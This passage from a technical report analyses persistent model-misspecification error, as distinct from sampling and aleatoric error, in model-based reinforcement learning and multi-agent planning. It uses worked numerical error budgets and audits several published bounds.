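A coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 whatever the weather has the same learning curve as the weather coin. Its whole floor of 0.24 is aleatoric, whereas only 0.20 of the weather coin's floor is aleatoric and the other 0.04 is the square of the persistent error, 0.2. Without more information, we cannot tell the two cases apart from any number of tosses. The squared loss approaches its floor like $1/n$, so fitting a $1/\sqrt n$ curve to it would give the wrong limit.

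The modeller can separate the two parts by repeating observations under the same conditions. Suppose the modeller tosses the coin twice each day. Two tosses of the constant coin match with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Two tosses of the weather coin match with probability 0.68 on dry days and 0.52 on wet days, or 0.60 on average. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 0.025, so the modeller would usually detect the difference of 0.08. Half the share of mismatched pairs estimates the aleatoric loss, which is 0.20 for the weather coin. Subtracting this from the total loss of 0.24 leaves a persistent error of 0.04, which the modeller can find without knowing that the weather causes it.

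Comparing repeats works only for causes that stay the same across them. If the weather changed between the two tosses, its effect would look like chance. A taxi company has a similar problem. It can compare two cars that took the same road in the same minute, but it cannot repeat a past day.

The analyst can also fit a richer model. For example, adding a barometer that is right nine times in ten reduces the coin's expected loss from 0.24 to about 0.214, so at least 0.026 of the simpler model's loss was not due to chance. If a richer model does not improve the predictions, that is weaker evidence that the loss is due to chance, because the model may lack the right variable or enough data to use it. The same difficulty applies to the cross-entropy of the traffic predictors discussed earlier.

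### Disagreement among fitted models

*Selective Dyna-style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota et al., 2021) names three sources of predictive uncertainty: randomness in the system, uncertainty about the model's parameters, and model inadequacy. Comparing the predictions of several fitted models of the same kind mainly measures parameter uncertainty.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, propose using such disagreement to decide where a planner should rely on a learned model. Their method has three steps:

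1. Train several neural networks, each on a different random resample of the data. Each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it.
2. Treat the predicted spread as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between networks as epistemic uncertainty.
3. Simulate trajectories for the planner, but stop a trajectory when the uncertainty at one step or the total along the trajectory passes a threshold.

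The threshold for a single step comes from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), in which Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues argue that the useful question is where to trust a model, not just for how many steps.

A small one-wheeled robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real-world practice and substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a nonlinear model. In work on safe exploration, a filter that avoids both failures and uncertain regions had no rigorous guarantee, but it reduced failures by a factor of about 100 compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures.

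However, Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that, within the trusted region, the ensemble is unbiased and converges to the truth as data accumulate. This rules out persistent error there, which is the error an analyst would want to detect. Their claim that disagreement indicates model error also depends on the networks having "sufficient model capacity".

The weather coin violates this assumption, as it did the calibration assumption behind M³-UCRL. If every model in the ensemble omits the weather and is trained on a resample of the same 10,000 tosses, the fitted biases will typically differ by less than 0.01, even though each is off by about 0.2. A threshold of 0.02 would therefore classify both dry and wet days as safe for planning.

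Low disagreement is still informative if the analyst has measured the total error separately. If the error estimated from same-day pairs is 0.2 and the fitted biases differ by only 0.01, a shortage of data cannot explain most of the error.

Comparing models from different classes is a better test of shared assumptions. If two models still differ by $D$ at some state and joint action after fitting to plenty of data, the triangle inequality implies that at least one is wrong by $D/2$ or more. A model with separate biases for dry and wet days will always differ from the single-bias model by about 0.2, so at least one is off by about 0.1 or more. The model that includes the weather predicts better, with a loss of 0.20 compared with 0.24. Even if the two models had agreed, both might have left out something else.

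### Randomised trials in the real system

A model can fit old records perfectly and still mispredict what a controller will earn. Suppose a dispatcher listens to flight news that the company does not record. An airport trip earns 8 when a full flight has landed and 2 otherwise, and the two cases are equally common. The dispatcher sends a car in 90% of the good cases and 10% of the bad ones, so airport trips in the log earn an average of $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 2 = 7.4$. A controller without the flight news would average only 5. If a station trip always earns 6, a planner that relies on the log will choose the airport and earn an average of 1 less per trip than it would at the station.

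This is confounding, because the hidden news affected both the dispatcher's choice and the result. More logs from this dispatcher would only make the estimate of 7.4 more precise. If the company picks 100 occasions for airport trips at random, the average will be close to 5, with a standard error of 0.3. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) addresses a similar problem in comparing language models when hidden factors influence who uses which one. It treats randomisation as the only source of unconfounded outcomes in its setting, and says that no amount of observational data can replace it.

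Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, an earlier version of their paper on misspecified simulators, divide a simulator's error into three parts:

- **History error** comes from ignoring past events that carry information about the hidden state. They treat it as negligible on the assumption that the effects of past hidden states fade quickly.
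- **Calibration–deployment shift** comes from the hidden state having a different distribution in the old records than it will have under the new controller. It includes both confounding and changes over time. Randomised trials can identify it, but only for the states and actions they cover.
- **The residual** is the difference between the simulator and a perfect fit to the old records. It includes errors from a restricted model class and from a finite sample.

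Parikh and colleagues call the residual irreducible by any further interaction with the real world, which is true if the planner uses trials only to correct for the shift and otherwise keeps the fitted simulator. But wherever a trial has measured an action's average result, the planner could use that measurement instead of the simulator's prediction, which would remove both errors there. A longer historical log would also reduce the sampling error in the residual. In this report's terms, the shift is persistent and the residual is partly epistemic.

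A trial alone measures only the combined error, but the old records can help divide it into a shift and a residual. Suppose the simulator predicts 7.0 for an airport trip, the old records average 7.4 and the trial averages 5.0. The shift is $7.4 - 5.0 = 2.4$, and the residual is $7.0 - 7.4 = -0.4$. They partly cancel, so the simulator's prediction is 2.0 too high. Fixing only the residual would raise the prediction to 7.4 and make it worse.

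The case studies test when such trials are worth running. In the mobile HIV testing case, a corridor separates an area with good records from one with poor records. The vans never reached the poorly recorded area when the simulator was updated only from their usual routes, but they did with planned exploration. In a vending-machine case, early experiments did better than passive updating only if the planning period was long enough for later gains to outweigh the initial losses.

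The later version of the paper explains why the probabilities of assigning actions in a trial should not depend on earlier results. Suppose an action would earn 4 for half the drivers and 8 for the other half. If an adaptive dispatcher assigns the action with probability 0.2 to the first group and 0.8 to the second, the average recorded result is 7.2, although the true average is 6. Using the same probability for every driver avoids this problem. Dividing each result by its assignment probability also corrects it, provided every driver had some chance of receiving the action.

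Parikh and colleagues assume that one unit's action does not affect another's result, which fails if two cars compete for the same passengers. The company therefore cannot learn what fifty cars would earn at the airport by sending one randomly chosen car there. It could instead give the whole fleet the same randomly chosen instruction each evening, but twenty evenings with fifty cars would then provide only twenty independent trials, not a thousand.

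A company can sometimes avoid trials if it already knows what each action earns in each hidden situation. If airport trips earn 8 after full flights and 2 otherwise, and a controller that always sends cars to the airport now earns an average of 5, then half the trips must follow full flights. If hotel trips earn 4 and 7 in the same two situations, their average must be 5.5, even if no car has gone to a hotel recently. With three hidden situations, many mixtures could produce the same airport average, so the company would need results from other actions too. The later paper proves a general condition of this kind, but it also requires knowing these earnings for every action and situation.

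### Comparing predicted scores with real outcomes

A company can also run the same plans in its model and in reality, then compare the scores. Suppose 100 plans have an average predicted score of 7.0 and an average real score of 6.4, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2. Then the model overestimates these plans by about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.2.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, use paired scores while training language-model agents to do machine-learning research. Each proposed solution ordinarily has to run on real hardware before it gets a score. To save time, they ask another language model, which they call a world model, to predict the score. For a solution $\tau$ with real score $r(\tau)$, they write the predicted score as

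$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau),$$

where $b$ is the bias, which remains if one averages many predictions for the same solution, and $\xi$ is random noise with an average of zero.

The training process runs about 10% of the groups of solutions for real and also has the world model score them. It then fits an increasing function that maps predicted scores to real ones with the smallest squared error. For example, if solutions with a predicted score of 0.8 really score 0.6 on average, the function maps 0.8 to 0.6. The training process applies this correction to the other predictions and updates it as new pairs of predicted and real scores arrive.

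The noise estimate is the average squared difference that remains between corrected and real scores. When this estimate rises, training gives the real runs more weight. The estimate does not cleanly separate noise from bias. Suppose two solutions both have a predicted score of 0.6, but in reality one always scores 0.4 and the other always scores 0.8. No function of the predicted score can correct both, so their remaining biases count as noise.

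In the theory, training on uncorrected predictions leaves an error floor proportional to the square of the largest bias. Longer training does not lower this floor, and smaller training steps reduce only the effect of noise. Under further conditions, the correction divides the bias term by $1 + T/T_0$, where $T$ is the number of training steps and $T_0$ is a constant, so the term shrinks to a tenth of its size after $9T_0$ steps. Cases like the two solutions above show why these conditions matter.

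The table gives the average leaderboard percentile on two benchmarks for agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

| Training scores | 4B, MLE-Dojo | 4B, DSBench | 9B, MLE-Dojo | 9B, DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Both, uncorrected | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Both, noise weighting only | 14.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 31.2 |
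| Both, bias correction only | 15.7 | 28.1 | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| Both, with both corrections | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Mixing in some real runs did not by itself match training on real runs alone. Correcting the bias helped more than weighting for noise. Doing both outperformed real-run training on all four averages, using less than a third of the computing time for the larger agent and about a third for the smaller one. This is good evidence that a small number of real runs can make an imperfect model much more useful, at least when the real runs continue throughout training.

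A fitted model's epistemic error is systematic, like persistent error, because the model repeats the same wrong estimate each time. Bias alone therefore doesn't show which error is present. To find out which error caused the taxi model's overestimate of 0.6, the company could refit the model to four times as much data and score the same plans again. If the overestimate falls to about 0.3, it was probably epistemic. If it stays near 0.6, more of the same data is unlikely to help.

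Comparing whole distributions can reveal errors that average scores miss. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) trains a robot to interact with simulated fish, then tests it with live ones. Behaviour consistently varied more in the real experiments than in the simulation, and the paper concludes that the fish models need to represent differences between individuals. The test also focuses on situations that the robot's policy produces, which may be rare in ordinary recordings of fish.

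### Conditions that nobody has tried

None of the four methods can use a finite sample to rule out an error in conditions the sample does not include. The agents who behaved alike until payments passed a threshold were one example. In the later version of their paper, Parikh and colleagues compare a system that has not changed with one that has changed only in situations the current policy never reaches. Both systems produce identical records until someone enters one of those situations, so until then any alarm is equally likely to sound in either.

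They also prove a lower bound on the expected cost of testing for the change. Suppose entering such a situation costs at least 2 if nothing has changed. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the change must then have an expected cost of at least $2 \times (1 - 0.05 - 0.10) = 1.7$ in the unchanged system. This bound covers only the first visit. If outcomes are noisy, the test needs repeated visits and will cost more.

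Random sampling can put an upper bound on how common an undiscovered problem is. If serious failures occurred on 0.1% of trips, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 randomly chosen trips would be about 5%. Seeing none is therefore fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, but only for trips like those in the sample. A new controller that creates the conditions for these failures fifty times as often could still fail on almost 5% of its trips.

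Small errors are hard to exclude even in conditions the company has tested. Estimating a probability near one half to within 0.001, with 95% confidence, takes about 960,000 trials of one joint action in one state. A persistent error of 0.001 everywhere produces a floor of 19.8 at $\gamma = 0.99$, as the earlier table showed. Tests can support an upper limit on persistent error but cannot establish that it is zero.

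An analyst can extend test results to new conditions by assuming that the system changes gradually. Suppose the company has measured how often the airport road jams with 10 cars and with 14, and assumes that each extra car changes the probability by at most 0.02. The probability with 12 cars is then within 0.04 of both measured values. If the road jams whenever a thirteenth car arrives, the assumption is false, but tests with only 10 and 12 cars would not reveal it. Where no such assumption is credible, the analyst must allow for a total variation error of 1, the largest possible.

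## Working a complete error budget with numbers

Suppose a company controls two cars and chooses one of two actions for each car at every step. There are 10 states and four joint actions, so the company's model needs 40 transition distributions. An independent driver shares the streets and sometimes complains to the city about the company's cars. The company knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and uses a discount factor of 0.9, so no policy has a value above 10. It wants a bound on its planning loss that holds with 95% confidence.

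### From the assumptions to a total

The model leaves out what the independent driver remembers. The company assumes that his memory changes his chance of complaining at any step by at most 0.05, and that a complaint changes the next-state distribution by at most 0.2 in total variation distance. Since he either complains or doesn't, we can multiply the two bounds, so the persistent error is at most $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. The company cannot confirm the 0.05 from its logs, because they do not record his memory.

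The multiplier from model error to planning loss is $2 \times 0.9/0.1^2 = 180$, which gives an error floor of $180 \times 0.01 = 1.8$. This floor holds even if the comparison policy knows what the driver remembers, because his memory has no effect in the model and using it cannot raise a policy's value there.

For the epistemic error, suppose the company has $n$ independent records for each of the 40 pairs. A bound by Weissman and colleagues, which *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) restates, gives

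$$e_{\text{ep}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40 \times (2^{10}-2)/0.05)}{2n}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{13.62}{2n}}.$$

With 10 states, this is about 23% smaller than the bound used to compute the earlier sample sizes. The table adds the two parts of the loss, except in the last column, which applies Lobel and Parr's tighter bound to the total model error and doubles the result.

| Samples per pair | Epistemic part | Error floor | Total | Total with the tighter bound |
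|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.70 | 1.80 | 6.50 | 4.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 2.04 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.05 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.65 |

To promise a loss of at most 2.0, the company can allow only 0.2 for epistemic error. This requires

$$n = \frac{13.62}{2}\left(\frac{180}{0.2}\right)^2 = 5{,}516{,}100$$

samples per pair, or about 221 million in total. Substituting this $n$ into the error bound gives 0.00111, and multiplying by 180 gives 0.2, as required. The tighter bound needs only about 1.24 million samples per pair.

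Neither bound can certify a loss of 1.5 at any sample size, because both floors are above 1.5. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses Lobel and Parr's result to argue that further improvements must come from training the model differently rather than from a tighter analysis of the same error.

The company probably needs fewer than 5.5 million samples. A better statistical argument could reduce that number, but not the floor of 1.8. The loss is at most 1.8 plus whatever the controller would lose if the limit model were the true system, and any sample-size result for correct models can be used to bound that second part. The calculation above needs a number of samples that grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. According to Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, model-based methods can estimate the values of optimal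 actions with a number that grows only like $1/(1-\gamma)^3$.

Anyone reusing these figures should check two conventions. *CyberWorld* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, also adds two parts of a transition error and applies one multiplier to the sum, but its multiplier would be 360 here and the floor would be 3.6. Its proof allows values between −10 and 10, a range twice as wide as the company needs.

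The other convention is that $n$ is fixed in advance. If the company collects data until the bound looks good enough, the bound must hold at every sample count where collection might stop. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) divides the allowed failure probability among the possible counts to ensure this. With up to a million records per pair, 13.62 becomes 27.43, and the total at a million samples rises from 2.27 to 2.47.

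### What a pooled analysis would have claimed

A pooled analysis treats all model error as sampling error, which assumes that the model class is correct. It therefore omits the floor and gives loss bounds of 4.70, 0.47 and 0.05 for the three sample sizes. Under this analysis, about 55,000 samples per pair would be enough to guarantee a loss of at most 2.0, but the full bound requires a hundred times as many. The pooled analysis would also give a bound of 1.5 at about 98,000 samples per pair, where the full bound is 3.3.

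These claims can be false. Suppose the cars earn 1 per step on the independent driver's street and 0.95 per step elsewhere. Nobody cut him off while the company was collecting data, and he never complained. Just before the new controller starts, one of the company's cars cuts him off. He now complains on 5% of the steps the cars spend on his street, and one in five complaints makes the company lose its permit permanently.

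Each step on his street therefore has a 1% chance of ending all future earnings. The street's true value is $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.99) = 9.17$, but the model's estimate is 10. The other streets are worth 9.5, so the controller chooses his street and loses 0.33. This loss is within the full bound of 1.85, but it exceeds the 0.05 that a pooled analysis of 100 million samples per pair would have guaranteed as the maximum.

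The company would do better to change the model than to collect more of the same data. Suppose all that matters about the driver's memory is whether anyone has cut him off. Adding this variable to the model doubles the number of states to 20 and the number of pairs to 80, but removes the persistent error. The company can then promise a loss of at most 1.5 with 153,000 samples per pair, or about 12 million in total, which is about one-eighteenth of what it needed to promise 2.0 without the variable. But it needs records from after someone has cut him off, and the old logs contain none.

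### The same promise with ten agents

Suppose the company controls ten cars with two actions each, and the system still has 10 states. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ joint actions and 10,240 state-action pairs, so the logarithmic term rises from 13.62 to 19.16. If the persistent error is still at most 0.01, guaranteeing a loss of at most 2.0 takes about 7.8 million samples per pair, or 79 billion in total. The number per pair rises by 41%, but the total is 360 times as large.

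If each of the eight extra cars also adds one yes-or-no fact to the state, such as whether it has a passenger, there are 2,560 states and about 2.6 million pairs. The same method then needs more than a quadrillion samples. Assuming that the cars interact only in small groups could reduce this number, but may add a persistent error.

### Auditing a published bound

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) makes an assumption of this kind. In it, teams of agents must spread out over a set of landmarks without colliding. For each pair of agents, the method learns a Q-function, which estimates the discounted reward from taking a given joint action now and the pair's best actions afterwards. Adding up the Q-functions of all pairs gives a score for each joint action of the whole team. The agents then use the Max-Sum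 algorithm to search for the joint action with the highest score, by repeatedly exchanging messages about the scores they could achieve.

If $\hat Q$ is the learned sum and $Q^\star$ gives the true optimal values of the team's actions, their theorem states that

$$\max_{s,a}\left|\hat Q(s,a) - Q^\star(s,a)\right| \;\le\; O(1/\sqrt n) + \epsilon_{\text{NN}} + \frac{\beta + \epsilon_{\text{MS}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

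The left-hand side is the largest error in the value of any action. The method has no transition model, but we can classify the terms the same way, by whether more data would shrink them.

| Term | Definition in the paper | Kind of error | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | Error from splitting the team's problem into pairs | Persistent | Larger groups of agents |
| $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ | Gap between the best total score and the score Max-Sum finds | Optimisation | A better search |
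| $O(1/\sqrt n)$ | Error from a finite sample | Epistemic | More data |
| $\epsilon_{\text{NN}}$ | Smallest error the neural network could achieve | Persistent | A larger network |

The error floor therefore includes three of the four terms. To bound the lost value, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues multiply the whole sum by $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is correct for a controller that always picks the action with the highest $\hat Q$. Their experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, so each factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100.

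### Horizon factors in the structural term

The paper defines $\beta$ in two incompatible ways. The first definition uses a gap $G$, the largest amount by which the sum of the pairs' separate best scores exceeds the best total score the team can reach. The gap arises because each pair can choose its own best joint action, but an agent in two pairs can take only one action. The paper then sets $\beta = \gamma G/(1-\gamma)$, which already includes the effect on all later steps, but the theorem divides by $1-\gamma$ again.

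For example, suppose three agents A, B and C form the pairs AB and BC, and B goes left or right at each step. AB earns 1 if B goes left, and BC earns 1 if B goes right. The team earns 1 per step either way, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ every action has a value of 10. But AB's Q-function is computed as if B will always go left from the next step on, and BC's as if B will always go right. So going left now scores $10 + 9 = 19$, which is 9 too high. Here $G = 20 - 19 = 1$ and $\beta = 9$, which equals the error, while the theorem's structural term is 90.

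The proof uses the second definition, in which $\beta$ is the largest difference between two ways of updating the scores in one step. When the rewards add up over pairs, as the theorem assumes, these two updates are identical and $\beta$ is zero. In the example, $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ is also zero because Max-Sum is exact when the pairs form no cycles. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the theorem's error bound would then be zero, although the actual error is 9.

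At one point the proof also uses $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ for the gap from separate maximisation, $G$. With that definition the bound holds in this example, but the theorem's claim that $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ is zero when there are no cycles is no longer true.

The bound can be repaired. The recursion behind the simulation lemma shows that learning the pairs separately causes an error of at most $\gamma G/(1-\gamma)$. Max-Sum plays no part in what the Q-functions converge to, so its error matters only when the agents choose an action. If $\eta$ bounds the combined sampling and network error in the summed scores, the lost value is at most

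$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma G}{1-\gamma} + \eta\right) + \frac{\epsilon_{\text{MS}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier on $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ falls from 20,000 to 100. With the first definition, the multiplier on $\beta$ falls from 20,000 to 200. Even the repaired bound can be far too high. In the three-agent example, the team loses nothing, because every action's score is too high by the same amount.

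### What the sampling term hides

The notation $O(1/\sqrt n)$ leaves out constants that are very large here. The result that Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000. Its $n$ is the number of visits to the least-visited state and action. The result also bounds the error for only one pair of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the error in the summed scores can be 45 times larger. The same applies to $\epsilon_{\text{NN}}$, which the paper defines for one pair.

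The paper attributes this rate to *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003). The rate applies when the learning rate, which sets how far each new record moves an estimate, is about $1/t$ at the $t$-th visit. But *Learning Rates for Q-learning* also shows that with this learning rate, the time needed can grow exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$.

The problem occurs even with one state and one action whose reward is always zero. If the estimate starts at 1, each update moves it only slightly towards zero, and after $t$ visits the error is roughly proportional to $t^{-(1-\gamma)}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, halving the error takes $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as many visits, even though the data contain no noise.

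A learning rate of about $1/(1+(1-\gamma)t)$ fixes this. Li and colleagues prove that it gives an error of order $1/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt n)$, ignoring logarithms, when the learner samples every state and action equally often. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues suggest a learning rate proportional to $t^{-3/5}$. The error bound that Li and colleagues list for such rates shrinks only like $n^{-0.3}$, so a hundred times more data would reduce it by a factor of about 4 instead of 10. None of these results applies directly to the experiments, which train neural networks.

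### Which terms the experiments measure

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report no numerical value for $\beta$, $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$ or $\epsilon_{\text{NN}}$, and do not estimate the sampling error. They expect $\beta$ to be small because collision penalties are weak compared with the rewards for reaching landmarks. But their main reward leaves out collisions, and covering the landmarks also makes the agents depend on one another.

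For example, suppose agents A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 units from a landmark. The reward for the pair AB is the sum of how much farther the nearest agent would be without A, which is 1, and without B, which is 0. If C moves to within 1 unit, the pair's reward falls from 1 to 0, even though A and B have not moved. The pair's network does not receive C's position as input, so this error is persistent, like the one from the driver's memory. The paper assigns it to $\beta$, but the theorem assumes that each pair's reward depends only on that pair.

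The Max-Sum error would have been easy to measure for small teams. Each agent has 25 actions, so three agents have 15,625 joint actions and four have 390,625. The paper describes exhaustive search as tractable for both. Comparing the best score from exhaustive search with the score Max-Sum finds, in a sample of states, would directly estimate $\epsilon_{\text{MS}}$, though it would not give a worst-case bound. The paper states that Max-Sum is nearly optimal for up to ten agents but does not report such a comparison.

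The experiments measure landmark coverage and collisions. With three agents and no weight on collisions, the method covered 47.6% of landmarks with 0.0055 colliding pairs per step, averaged over two training runs. The competing method with the highest coverage reached 24.2%, with 0.0322 colliding pairs per step. These results are good evidence that the method outperforms those alternatives on this task, but they do not show how far it falls short of the optimum.

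Once the controller gives weight to collisions, it no longer follows the policy that its collision estimates assume. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantees do not strictly apply to the policy they run. A bound for that policy would need another term for this mismatch, and more data would not remove the mismatch.

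## Stating the guarantee and deciding whether to delegate

The company with two cars has an error floor of 1.8, so it can't promise that its controller will approach the best policy, however much data it collects. It can still make weaker promises, and one of them may justify delegated control, where the controller directs the cars and a fallback, such as a human dispatcher, stays ready to take over. Whether delegation is justified depends on how much the fallback itself loses.

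### What a floor does to a promise

Write $B$ for the error floor. The table shows how it changes the usual forms of guarantee.

| Guarantee | Without persistent error | With an error floor $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The loss approaches 0 | The loss approaches $B$ or less |
| Sample size | Some $n$ is enough for every target above 0 | Some $n$ is enough for every target above $B$ |
| Regret over $T$ episodes | At most of order $\sqrt T$ | At most of order $\sqrt T$, plus $BT$ |

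For the two cars, the number of samples per pair that guarantees a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ is

$$n = \frac{220{,}644}{(\varepsilon - 1.8)^2}.$$

This formula gives the earlier figure of 5.5 million for a target of 2.0 and more than two billion for a target of 1.81. It has no solution for targets of 1.8 or below. A company that announces a target before estimating the floor may therefore commit itself to one that no amount of data can meet.

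The extra term in the regret can be hard to notice at first. In the earlier district example, a persistent error of 0.05 adds 0.0052 to the regret per step. If learning adds $\sqrt T$ in total, and we ignore the cross term between the two errors, then after 10,000 steps learning has added 100 and the persistent error 52. After a million steps, they have added 1,000 and 5,200. The persistent error contributes more than learning only after about 37,000 steps, so the regret in a short trial could easily look like that of ordinary learning.

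### Regret when the features are wrong

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) works out such a regret bound in detail. A behaviour foundation model contains a family of policies, which developers train in advance without a particular task in mind. Each policy suits a reward of the form $z^\top\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of $d$ features of the state and $z$ is a list of weights. For a delivery robot, the features might be speed and battery use, and the weights set how much each counts.

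The OpTI-BFM algorithm has to find the weights for a new task by acting and observing rewards. It keeps a region of weights that fit the rewards so far, and picks the policy with the highest predicted return under any weights in that region. If the features describe the rewards exactly and the model predicts future features exactly, the regret over $n$ episodes is of order $d\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

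Rupf and colleagues then allow for two mismatches. The rewards can differ from $z^\top\phi(s)$ by up to $\zeta$, and the model's prediction of the discounted sum of future features can be off by up to $\xi$. The bound becomes

$$\tilde O(d\sqrt n) + \zeta\,\tilde O(nd) + \xi\,\tilde O(n\sqrt{dn}),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Both mismatches are persistent with respect to the data that the algorithm collects, because further episodes change neither the features nor the pre-trained predictions. More pre-training might reduce $\xi$.

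The second term is the familiar one that grows in proportion to time. The third grows like $n^{1.5}$, so it allows an average loss per episode that increases without limit. That can't be a real effect, because the rewards are bounded, so the loss in each episode is too. In the full expression behind Rupf and colleagues' summary, the $n^{1.5}$ term is multiplied by both $\zeta$ and $\xi$, so it disappears if either mismatch is zero. They also acknowledge that one step in deriving the term is crude.

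A small change to the algorithm removes the $n^{1.5}$ term. The theory already assumes that the true weight vector has length at most $S$, so the planner can discard any longer candidates. The feature error then changes each policy's predicted return by at most $\xi S$. It adds at most twice that, $2\xi S$, to the loss in each episode, as in the bound on planning loss, so the total again grows in proportion to $n$.

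The guarantee has two other limits. Someone has to supply a bound on the persistent error in advance, because the algorithm must widen its region of plausible weights by an amount that depends on $\zeta$. Rupf and colleagues also measure regret against the policy for the best-fitting weights, not the best possible policy for the task. If the features leave out something important, the policy they compare against may be poor, and the regret doesn't include its shortfall.

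In simulated control tasks that violated the exact assumptions, OpTI-BFM identified the task within a few episodes. It eventually matched or beat the standard method, which fits the weights to far more labelled data. Both methods use the same features, so the comparison shows that the algorithm learns efficiently but not how much performance is lost by using those features.

### A persistent error that costs only a constant

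A persistent error does not necessarily add a loss in every episode. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that assigns work to several language-model agents. Each agent has a hidden persona that determines how it responds to an assignment. One example is a ride-hailing platform whose drivers may avoid long trips or work only when prices are high.

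The HARP method starts with a list of possible personas and stores, for each agent, a separate probability for every persona. In every episode it draws a persona for each agent from these probabilities, plans as if the draw were correct, and updates the probabilities from the agents' responses using Bayes' rule. With ten agents and four personas, it stores 40 numbers, while a joint table covering every combination of personas would need over a million.

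Separate updates give exactly the same result as a joint table if personas do not affect how the environment changes, each agent's response depends only on its own persona, and the personas are independent at the start. The regret over $K$ episodes then grows at most like $\sqrt K$. If these conditions fail, the bound gets worse in proportion to the violation. But if each agent's response still depends only on its own persona and the personas are different enough, the extra regret is constant in $K$.

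For example, suppose a driver accepts 20% of long trips, and the company's model has a reluctant persona who accepts 30% and a willing one who accepts 70%. The reluctant persona's rate is 10 percentage points too high for this driver and will stay that way. Still, each refusal multiplies the odds in favour of "reluctant" by 7/3, and each acceptance divides them by the same amount. After ten offers, the typical odds are about 160 to 1. If the company then makes the same assignments as it would with the correct rate, it loses something only while it is still unsure which persona fits the driver.

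The result depends on the personas being far enough apart. Suppose the alternative is a moderate persona that accepts 30% of long trips, and the model gives the reluctant persona a rate of 5% instead of 20%. The driver's true rate of 20% fits the moderate persona better, so the probabilities converge to the wrong persona and the company may incur a loss in every episode.

HARP can also get stuck when one assignment looks best under nearly every combination of personas and reveals nothing about them. Shi and colleagues show that identifying the personas can then take exponentially many episodes. A variant called HARP⁺ adds a bonus for assignments where the personas predict different rewards, which limits the early loss to a constant. In a game where three agents contribute to a shared fund, HARP⁺ had the lowest average regret of any method that did not know the personas, with all four language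 models tested. The runs lasted only 20 episodes, too few to tell $\sqrt K$ growth from linear growth. In a separate test on open-ended dialogue, the probabilities updated correctly but the scores did not improve.

### Worst-case promises over a set of models

A company can also include the persistent error in the goal. A robust Markov game starts from a nominal model and considers every model within a chosen distance of it. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) uses total variation distance, with a radius $\sigma_i$ for each agent $i$. An agent's robust value is its lowest value under any model within its radius. The goal is a probability distribution over joint policies under which no agent could raise its expected robust value by more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to another policy before the joint policy is drawn.

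The company can make $\varepsilon$ as small as it likes by drawing enough samples from the nominal model, so this guarantee has no floor. The persistent error is now in $\sigma_i$. If the limit model is off by up to 0.01, a set around it needs a radius of at least 0.01 to be sure of containing the true system. The company has to choose that radius on the same grounds as before, and it can't check the choice by drawing more samples from the nominal model.

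A robust value also differs from a suboptimality bound in what it guarantees. It is a minimum for what the controller will earn, while a suboptimality bound limits how far the controller falls below a comparison policy. The independent driver's street is worth 10 in the model but really 9.17, because of the 1% chance per step of losing the permit. The other streets are worth 9.5. A robust planner with a radius of 0.01 everywhere allows for this danger on every street, so it values his street at 9.17 and the others at 8.72. It still chooses his street and loses 0.33. Its guarantee of at least 9.17 is true, but the decision is no better. If the company allows for the danger only on his street, the planner compares 9.17 with 9.5 and chooses correctly. A robust planner therefore needs information about where the model might be wrong as well as by how much.

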